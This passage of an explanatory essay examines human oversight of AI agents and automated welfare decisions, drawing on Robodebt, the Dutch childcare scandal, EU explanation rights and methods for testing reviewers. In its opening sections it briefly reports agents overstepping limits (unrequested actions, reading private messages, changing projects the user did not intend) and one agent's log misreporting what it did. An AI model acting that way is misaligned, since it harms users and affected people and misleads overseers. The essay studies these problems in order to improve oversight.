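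The rules did badly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. "Never" rules blocked everything they covered. The comparison probably makes approving each action look more effective than it is, because 18 requests in plain language are too few to tire anyone. Real requests can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

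Users may reject so many plans because plans are short enough to read. They may also reject a sound plan after changing their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues point to developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That finding comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, about relatively small tasks. In the welfare office, "add up the claimant's wages" would look fine in a plan but wouldn't reveal the double counting.

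Enforced limits apply even when nobody is watching, but somebody has to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. An agent can also stay within its limits and still do something its user didn't intend. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed others too, which its permissions allowed.

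Logs help only if people can find the errors in them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that browses the web. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it, though the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the new display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

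An organisation can use different arrangements for different levels of risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent carry out routine, reversible actions and log them, announce medium-risk ones with perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and wait for approval before anything irreversible or costly. In the welfare office, the caseworker might then approve only the final decision on each claim. That would cut approvals from 500,000 to 10,000 and again give the caseworker just under a minute for each.

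### People who never chose the agent

Such a scheme depends on who judges the risk. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only permission. Reading leaves the user's files unchanged, but the people described in those files can't undo the disclosure. Still, 62% of respondents said they would never share sensitive data. In Yan's experiment, one of the unrequested actions was to read private messages, and the other people in those conversations would have had no say. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 12 allowed it, compared with 19 of the 35 under rules set in advance.

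A weakness of making the user the overseer is that the user gains from the finished task, while much of the harm may fall on someone else. Separating the two roles therefore matters more for people who are affected by the agent but don't use it than for the user.

Someone who receives an agent's message can usually reply to the person or organisation the agent was writing for, but they may not know that an agent wrote it, and the agent may also answer the reply. People whose email the agent deleted from the researcher's inbox are worse off, because they might know only that she hadn't answered. They could ask her what happened, but she would need a record of the deletions to tell them.

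People whose data an agent handles have a firmer right in the European Union. The GDPR lets them ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, and ask what it used the data for and who received it. They have to know which organisation to ask, and they are not automatically entitled to the agent's whole log. The right does not apply when a private individual uses an agent for purely personal purposes.

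Maintainers, who look after shared software projects, are in a stronger position because they can see which account proposed a change, compare the code before and after, and refuse it. Before accepting a change, they can also require the contributor to explain what the agent did and how they tested it. According to Anthropic, the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. But checking takes the maintainer's time, and it may not happen. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which projects accepted changes co-written by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than changes by people alone.

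Most other non-users can't set conditions, so the record must exist before they ask for it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handover between agents. This design proposal gives nobody a legal right. A full chain would also expose other people's data, so a claimant would do better with an extract showing what the agent did about her claim, when it did so, what information it used, and who approved it. The office could keep such a record without much objection from its staff, since 58% of the practitioners in the survey wanted lasting logs for themselves. For the claimant to use it, the agent's letters would have to mention that an agent was involved and name a person she can contact.

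## How can affected people correct a wrong decision?

A record of the decision and a name to contact are useful because a claimant can often see at once what has gone wrong. The caseworker checks the recommendation against the file, so if the file is wrong, only a comparison with what happened, which the claimant can make, will reveal the error. Contestation, in which a person subject to a decision challenges it and has it reconsidered, brings the claimant's knowledge into the process.

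Victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme were well placed to notice its mistake. The software took a person's annual earnings from tax data and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights before comparing them with the income the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. She knows when she was working, but a reviewer who sees only the annual total cannot tell that she hid nothing. According to Austaxpolicy, averaging worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

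Claimants won't find every error. They have little reason to report one in their favour, and may not recognise the misuse of a rule they have never read. Even those who could spot an error need to know there is something to question, get a usable explanation, and reach someone with the authority to change the result. The office also has to look for the same error in other cases for a correction to help anyone else.

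### Knowing that a system was used

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Levitina (2024) warns in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that an organisation with a human reviewer might read this duty narrowly and not tell people, who would then struggle to find out that the review was only a formality. A caseworker who confirms everything can therefore leave claimants worse off than openly automated decisions would, because the claimants also lose the notice. Levitina proposes always telling people when automation was used and how much a person contributed. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will partly do this for high-risk systems, since it also covers systems that only assist with a decision.

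Public registers are of limited help. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that a British government register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools by November 2025, including one that scores the risk of welfare claims. A claimant can learn from the register that a department has such a tool, but not whether the tool affected her claim.

Affected people also have to receive the notice. Deanna Amato, who later helped end Robodebt, found out about her debt in January 2019, when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to The Conversation, the benefits agency said it had overpaid her A$2,754 while she was a student in 2012, and had sent its letters to an old address.

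### An explanation she can use

In the case behind the leading European ruling on explanations, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that implied very good credit and said it had weighted certain data about her equally.

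In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people affected by automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". This right follows from Article 15, the right of access to one's data, and its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

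That kind of explanation works best alongside the data used in the decision. Suppose the welfare software counts a claimant's wages of €350 a week twice, and the weekly limit is €500. If the office tells her only that she would have qualified if she earned €200 less a week, she may conclude that she earns too much. If it adds that it counted €700 a week, she can see the mistake. The Court noted that Article 15 separately covers the data, so a claimant should ask for both.

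Checking whether an explanation is true is harder. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had given the customer, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice did not require all this. If an organisation says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally put trade secrets first. This compromise is sensible, but the customer may have to rely on someone else to verify the explanation.

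Going to court is also slow, and few people would pursue a case for years over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The European ruling came more than five years later, and the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency must disclose.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone subject to a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already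 provide the same right.

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the European Commission's first proposal for the Act contained no individual remedies. BEUC (2026), a federation of consumer organisations that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article doesn't state this purpose, though a court could reach the same conclusion by following the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Until the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, it is unclear how far people can use Article 86.

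### Reaching someone who can change the result

An explanation does little for a claimant unless someone has to consider her reply. When the ground for automating a decision is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When the ground is a law, as it normally would be for a public benefits office, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, point out that the GDPR doesn't specify these measures. Welfare claimants therefore depend largely on their country's appeals system.

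Article 22(3) does not expressly require that a human hear the challenge, but Levitina argues that it must be read that way. She adds that the affected person cannot influence how good the reviewer is. A second caseworker who has the same file and the same one minute to decide will probably repeat the first one's mistake. An appeal therefore helps only if the second caseworker sees the claimant's evidence and has the time and authority to act on it.

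Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 an unenforceable "second-class right", like the 1995 provision it replaced. That is somewhat too harsh, since in one of their own examples Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for failing to give its riders the article's safeguards. But a fine doesn't give a rider a new decision while they still need the work.

### Robodebt

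None of these European rights requires an organisation that corrects a decision about one person to check for the same error in decisions about others. The harm from lacking such a requirement is clearest in Robodebt, where people won their appeals for years while the scheme carried on.

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. University of Sydney (2023) gives a higher figure of 526,000 people. The court referred to many documented deaths connected to these debts. The harm also reached people who had never received a demand, and the latest settlement covers those who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death of someone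 close to them.

Anyone who received a letter could object, and the scheme relied on welfare recipients to catch its software's errors. If a person did not explain the difference between the two income figures, the government treated it as a debt. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to account for wages from years before. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge described many recipients as vulnerable and "ill-equipped" to understand or challenge the debts.

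Some people objected anyway and won. The University of Sydney counts 220 tribunal findings of illegality that the government ignored and did not appeal, or about one for every 2,000 people with a debt. Each ruling could help the person who brought the case, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Appeals to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times quotes the official inquiry's finding that, by not appealing, the government was "shielded from the adverse publicity".

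A manager said her appeals branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but a few could have sorted the rulings by subject and noticed that the tribunal kept rejecting the same method. Officials also had 2014 advice from their own lawyers that averaging might not be lawful.

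A test case finally stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) describes how the organisation took Amato's case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging was unlawful. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, whether or not the person had objected.

Compensation has taken much longer. A class action led to a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry, a royal commission, then uncovered documents that supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million more in compensation, with the last payments expected in July 2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever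 class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

About 125,000 people are due a share of the robodebt settlement, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is less than a third of those with unlawful debts, probably in part because people had to register for the settlement. The cancellation of debts in 2020 didn't require an application.

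The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier rulings with wider implications. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and that disputed debts not be recovered during the dispute unless a law expressly allows it. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

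### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, appeals failed for a different reason, because the courts upheld the decisions.

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and reclaims it if they weren't entitled to it. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It then demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications staff would check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff received no explanation of why an application had a high risk score. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that the model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

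Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Authorities took some of the children into care, although how far the scandal caused this is disputed. Many parents objected, but the tax authority answered slowly and gave parents and judges incomplete files. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted that the law required the authority to reclaim everything, however small the parent's mistake. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation, but the government was slow to act.

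Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the matter, and in October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation of the law. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. Parents whom the state recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. Later schemes also pay some former partners, and the parents' children receive between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on age.

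In Australia, tribunals ruled correctly, but the department did not apply their rulings to other people. Dutch courts made a ruling that applied to everyone's case, and the inquiry condemned it. Applying an appeal ruling to similar cases helps only if the ruling is right, so claimants also need some way to reopen a bad precedent.

### How many errors appeals correct

American health insurance provides some of the best figures on how often people appeal, though they cover all refusals, not just those that software helped to make. KFF, a health research organisation, analysed refusals from 2023 by two kinds of private plan. It looked at requests for approval before treatment made to Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly serve people over 65, and at claims for payment made to Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act.

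| Type of plan | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 11.7% | 81.7% | About 9.6% |
| Marketplace | Under 1% | 44% | Under 0.5% |

These figures show that very few decisions may be corrected even when a high proportion of appeals succeed. We can't tell from them how many refusals were wrong, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. Figures for refusals that definitely involved AI are scarcer and less reliable. In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families alleged that the company used software to cut short payment for care, that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The company denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

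Appeals can correct few errors if few people appeal. If one wrongly refused claimant in ten appeals and nine in ten of those appeals succeed, the office corrects 9% of wrong refusals. In the welfare office, suppose 250 of the software's 500 monthly errors are wrong refusals and the caseworker confirms them all. Then 25 claimants appeal, 22 or 23 win, and more than 225 get nothing. If every appeal succeeded, the office would still correct only 10% of wrong refusals, whereas doubling the number of appeals at the current success rate would raise the share to 18%.

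Some corrections also come too late. A family that wins its case after eight months recovers the money, but it may not get back the flat it lost in the third month.

### Who does the work of objecting?

Relying on people to contest decisions leaves the job of finding errors to those who may have just lost their income, and it favours those with the time, confidence and language to argue. It can also seem to save work if an office doesn't count the claimant's time. Suppose an appeal takes a claimant five hours, while a caseworker who spends ten minutes checking each claim finds one error in every 20. The caseworker spends three hours and 20 minutes per error, which is less than the claimant spends on one appeal. In this example, relying on appeals moves the work to an unpaid claimant without reducing it.

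Lazcoz and de Hert would rely less on an individual's right to human intervention and more on the organisation's duty to show that the intervention is meaningful. They are right that the main responsibility belongs to the organisation, but it still needs appeals to learn what only the claimant knows. It should treat appeals as a last check, not as a substitute for its own oversight.

Representatives can do much of the work of an appeal. Victoria Legal Aid needed very few clients to end Australia's Robodebt scheme, which had continued after the government lost hundreds of tribunal cases. If a welfare charity's help raised the share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal from 10% to 30%, and the success rate stayed the same, the office would correct 27% of the errors. This help requires money, and the royal commission into Robodebt asked the Australian government to consider legal aid's role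 during the scheme when deciding how to fund legal aid.

People can also complain collectively, which spreads the cost and draws attention to the practice behind the individual decisions. The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and countries can allow such organisations to act without being asked. But collective cases are slow. The Robodebt class action began in November 2019, and its last payments will come nearly nine years later.

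Automatic reopening helps people who never object. Suppose 100 of the 250 wrong refusals happened because the software counted wages twice. If the office searches for the same fault after the first successful appeal and corrects all 100, appeals about other faults bring the number of corrected refusals to about 114, or 45% of the errors instead of 9%. The office can do this only if it recorded what information the software used in each case. It should also pause the affected decisions while it searches, or the software will keep producing wrong refusals.

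These measures do much less for people who have no decision to appeal:

| Measure | Claimant's children and other dependants | Bystanders, such as an injured pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Gain if the claimant wins | Can get help to sue or complain, but only after the harm |
| Collective complaints | May get compensation of their own if the case includes them | Can share costs if the same product has injured several people |
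| Automatic reopening | Regain the household's income without anyone having to object | Have no case to reopen, though repairing the fault may protect the next person |

Even a collective case can leave dependants out. The original Robodebt class action did not include bereaved relatives, and they could share in the 2026 settlement only because both sides agreed to add them and the court allowed it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives neither a claimant's child nor an injured pedestrian a right to an explanation, because neither is subject to a decision. The Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken its rules. A pedestrian could complain without having a decision to appeal, but she would not get compensation this way, and she would first have to find out that an AI system was involved.

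## How is the effectiveness of oversight tested?

Appeals reveal some of the errors that reviewers let through, but only after the harm has occurred and only when somebody complains. The welfare office has to test the review itself to find out how well its caseworkers protect claimants.

### What to measure

The test should compare the harm people suffer when a caseworker reviews the software's recommendations with the harm from the software alone and from caseworkers without software.

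Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they spot bad outputs and override them. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone. Passing a test of one doesn't guarantee passing the others. The office could test handover by switching the software off for a morning and seeing whether caseworkers can still decide claims. The caseworker who catches 60% of errors is fairly good at error detection but falls short of synergy, because their review raises the total number of errors from 500 a month to 580.

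Most tests count errors because harm is harder to observe. Correcting a €20 overpayment then counts as much as correcting a refusal that would have made a family lose its flat. An office can reduce this problem by recording the money at stake, the length of any delay and the number of people who depend on each claim.

### Indicators that mislead

An office's computers already produce plenty of figures about its reviewers, and managers may be tempted to treat them as a test. Each has at least two explanations:

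| Figure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement with the software | The software is usually right | The caseworker confirms everything |
| Many overrides | The caseworker corrects many errors | The caseworker spoils many correct decisions |
| A long time per claim | The caseworker reads carefully | The screen is slow, or the file stayed open over lunch |
| Few successful appeals | Few decisions are wrong | Claimants don't know how to appeal |
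| High trust in the software | Experience has shown staff that it is reliable | Staff have stopped checking |

VioGén's 95% agreement rate fits either explanation. Changes in the rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the office buys software that makes 100 errors a month instead of 500, a perfect caseworker's agreement rate rises from 95% to 99%, but a caseworker who is losing interest might show the same rise.

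Another problem with override counts is that managers can easily turn them into a target. The caseworker in the example makes 680 overrides a month, of which 300 are right. A bonus for overriding would probably increase total overrides much faster than correct ones.

The average time spent per claim can rule out thorough checking but can't confirm it. If the average is 58 seconds, most claims can't have had a ten-minute check, but an average of ten minutes doesn't prove that most of them did.

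Appeals give a biased sample of mistakes because claimants rarely contest those in their favour. An office that judged its review by appeals would therefore learn almost nothing about payments it should not have made. It could also improve its figures without reducing mistakes, for example by using a longer appeal form that discouraged people from appealing.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

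The catch rate and the false override rate avoid these ambiguities because they account for whether the software was right. But they don't show why a reviewer missed an error. The reviewer may have been unable to recognise it, or may have judged the case correctly until they saw the software's suggestion.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people decide when to follow AI. Ten used a newer pair of measures that can separate these explanations. Participants usually make a first judgment, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.

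Suppose two caseworkers each catch 42 of 100 wrong recommendations. Working alone, the first would have decided 45 of the 100 claims correctly, and she kept her decision on 42 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 93%. The second would have decided 84 correctly but accepted the wrong recommendation on half of them, so his is 50%. She needs better training or information, while he needs protection from the software's influence. Self-reliance has to be measured alongside AI reliance, because a person who never changes their mind scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

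The two measures leave out every case in which the first judgment and the advice agree, including those in which both are wrong. This omission matters to claimants. If a claimant enters monthly wages as weekly ones, the caseworker and the software may both wrongly refuse the claim for the same reason, and neither measure would count the error.

A caseworker who normally sees the recommendation straight away may also act differently when she has to give her own judgment first. In a crossover experiment, each person instead works through cases both with and without the software. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites one in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

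Results from the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed may not apply to an office, because 20 of the 22 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The office would do better to test its own staff with the same measures.

### The reviewer's causal share

A different approach is to ask how much of the outcome comes from the person. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a formula for this. Where the software recommends and the person decides, it is

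causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the final decision, Y is the recommendation, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision with probability p, H equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the decision without any information on the claim, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision and 1 if the decision is unrelated to the recommendation.

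Suppose the welfare software recommends paying half of the 10,000 claims and refusing the other half, and makes 250 errors in each direction. The formula then gives these results:

| Caseworker | Overrides | Causal share | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Makes no mistakes | 500 | 29% | 0 |
| Overrides 500 claims at random | 500 | 29% | 950 |
| Catches 60% and wrongly overrides 4% | 680 | 36% | 580 |
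| Tosses a coin | About 5,000 | 100% | About 5,000 |
| Reverses everything | 10,000 | 0% | 9,500 |

The causal share doesn't measure benefit, since the perfect caseworker and the random one have the same share, and the coin-tosser has the highest possible. It also doesn't show whether the software influenced the person. A perfect caseworker who never looked at the recommendations would still have a share of 29%, because she and the software would usually both be right. A court therefore could not use this formula to determine whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score, as in the SCHUFA case.

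*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports the same gap between share and benefit in a laboratory experiment. Sixty people sorted items into intact and defective ones with the help of two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers gave some participants less information than others. With the better system, these participants would have done best with a causal share of 12%, but their actual share was 46%. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.0 with the system's help, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by simply following it.

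The formula is most useful as a warning, because a share close to zero means that the reviewer adds almost nothing to the outcome, whatever their job description. But the share is an average over many decisions made under stable conditions, so it can't be used to divide the blame for a single refusal. To predict the share before a system is in use, Douer and Meyer also assume a rational person who knows exactly how good the automation is, and this person is close to the idealised operator.

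### Comparing decisions with and without review

The easiest useful comparison is between the software's recommendations and the final decisions, which requires no experiment if the office keeps a record of both. The two differ only where the caseworker overrode the software. Investigating the month's 680 overrides would show that the review added 80 errors, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The investigation would not find the 200 errors that the caseworker confirmed, but those would have occurred without the review too.

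To find out how well caseworkers would decide claims without the software, the office needs a trial. It could assign claims at random to the software alone, a caseworker alone, or the two together. Where the law doesn't allow the software to decide alone, the office could record what the software would have decided. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5% in one group from 5.8% in another, the office would have to investigate about 12,500 claims in each.

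A randomised trial can also measure what happens to people after the decision, such as debt or eviction, which no check of the file can reveal. However, the trial has to keep its groups separate. In their bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that seeing a recommendation in one case did not affect the judge's decision in the next, and they used only first arrests to make this more plausible. A caseworker who sees recommendations all morning may learn what the software tends to recommend and apply it to unaided claims in the afternoon. The office could avoid this by assigning each caseworker to only one group, but it would then need a lot of caseworkers.

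*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that experiments may underestimate how well human-AI teams can perform, because people need experience and feedback on the right answers to learn when to trust advice. That is a good reason to run a trial for weeks instead of an afternoon. But if caseworkers never learn how their claims turned out, a trial that gives feedback after every claim would test them under better conditions than they have at work.

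### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the bail studies, nobody could see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This selective labels problem distorts any test that uses only recorded outcomes. A bank that checked only the loans it had granted would find the ones it should have refused, but not the applicants it had wrongly turned down. If police protect a woman and nobody attacks her, they can't tell whether the protection prevented an attack or she was never in danger.

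Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this partly by calculating limits on how well the tool would have done alone. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and followed it in 716, so replacing the judge with the tool would not have changed those 716 decisions. In another 162, the judge released the defendant without payment although the tool recommended cash bail, and court records show how those defendants behaved.

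That leaves 70 cases in which the judge required cash bail against the tool's advice. If all 70 people would have got into trouble without cash bail, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the tool was right every time. The difference between the judge's error rate and the tool's could therefore vary by up to about 15 percentage points. Data from the other half of the trial narrow this range. The method works best when the decision-maker and the tool mostly agree, because fewer outcomes are missing.

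The welfare office has an easier task because a family's entitlement depends on facts that already existed when the office decided. An investigator can establish those facts whether the office paid or refused. A bank could grant loans to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept some losses, but police can't experiment with women's protection in this way.

### Seeded errors

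The catch rate is harder to measure than the effect of overrides, because the office has to know about the errors that everyone missed. The number of errors it needs comes from the usual formula for a percentage:

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m²

Here c is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 369.

| | Claims needed | Time to establish the right answers |
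|---|---|---|
| Real claims, 5% wrong | About 7,400 | About 1,230 hours |
| Real claims, 1% wrong | About 36,900 | About 6,150 hours |
| Seeded errors | 369 | Little, if the office already knows the answers |

The office receives 7,400 claims in less than a month, and the main obstacle is the time needed to investigate each one for ten minutes to find the 369 errors. If the office instead places seeded errors in the workload, the caseworker's part of the test takes about six hours at the usual speed. Airports use this method with fictional threats, and Anthropic used it with dangerous commands. Measuring the false override rate requires a similar test with recommendations known to be correct.

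The result is valid only if caseworkers treat seeded errors like real ones. But they might recognise a seeded claim by an old form or a familiar name, and they may be more careful while they know a test is under way. Telling caseworkers that seeding happens all year, without saying which claims are seeded, would reduce this second problem and seems fairer than testing them in secret.

How the office creates the test errors probably matters more. The easiest way is to take old claims where the recommendation was clearly correct and reverse it. But real errors tend to occur where the documents are confusing, so caseworkers might catch 80% of the reversed recommendations and only 40% of the real errors. The office could instead use real errors from past appeals, but these include only errors that claimants were able to notice. With either method, the office can't seed a kind of error it doesn't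 know about.

The office can check for such differences by comparing how long caseworkers spend on seeded and ordinary claims, and by asking them afterwards to guess which were seeded. It should also compare the catch rate for seeded errors with the estimated catch rate for real ones.

### Second reviews and audits of the job

That estimate can come from a blind second review, in which another caseworker decides a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Suppose the office has investigated all 680 overrides and now takes a random 500 of the 9,320 claims that the caseworker confirmed. The sample would contain about 11 missed errors. Because such a small count can vary considerably by chance, the catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 75%. This is too imprecise to rank caseworkers, but it would show that a seeded-error test that had put the rate at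 90% was too optimistic.

Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly dispute 2% of right ones, they will disagree with about 20 of the 500 confirmations and be wrong in roughly half of those cases. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements.

None of these tests shows why a reviewer fails, so the office also needs to examine the reviewer's job. Levitina argues that the impact assessments required by the GDPR should also cover the human reviewers, including what the job demands of them and how well they perform. An auditor could divide the available hours by the number of claims, compare the bonus scheme with the stated purpose of the review, and trace twenty overrides to see whether managers reversed any. This takes a few days and should come first, so that the office can fix a problem such as caseworkers having 58 seconds for a ten-minute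 check before it pays for a trial.

### Results for each affected group

A review can reduce the total number of errors and still harm some of the people it should protect. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants have irregular wages, and their payslips make caseworkers suspicious. Among claimants with steady wages, caseworkers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 0.5% of the correct recommendations. Among those with irregular wages, caseworkers catch 40% of the errors and wrongly override 10% of the correct recommendations.

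| Claimants | Claims | Errors by the software alone | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 9,000 | 400 | 203 |
| Irregular wages | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 353 |

The office could truthfully report that human review had cut errors by 29% overall, even though it had raised them by half for claimants with irregular wages, who would be better off if the software decided alone.

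Measuring catch rates by group requires larger tests. To measure the rate for irregular earners to within 5 percentage points, the office again needs about 369 known errors, all from that group, which would take nearly four months to occur naturally. It also has to record which group each claimant belongs to. If it doesn't record whether claimants have children, it can't find out whether its review protects families less well than single people.

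### Testing compliance with the law

An office that has done all this would know much more than the law clearly requires. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests under the EU's AI Act to fall between a simple checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has been trained, and whether the system has a stop button. The welfare office could answer yes to all three and still give the overseer less than a minute to review each claim.

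An experiment would show whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly, but it needs specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat it, since a software update or a change of staff could make the results obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. A stricter version seems better for high-risk systems, where oversight would fail on a bad checklist result alone but would still need an experiment after a good one.

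An inexpensive standard test for automation bias would help, but Laux and Ruschemeier caution that psychologists still disagree about how well a similar test, the long-established Implicit Association Test for unconscious social bias, predicts behaviour. Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal procedure can judge whether the outcome of a legal procedure was correct. Langer and colleagues warn that without a clear standard, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Setting the pass mark before the test would make that harder.

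Standards bodies are still working on the details. A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October. According to the summary of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore cover workload in less detail, since the welfare office controls that. A companion draft from CEN-CENELEC covers logging, without which nobody could investigate overrides. The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is for organisations of every type but contains only guidance.

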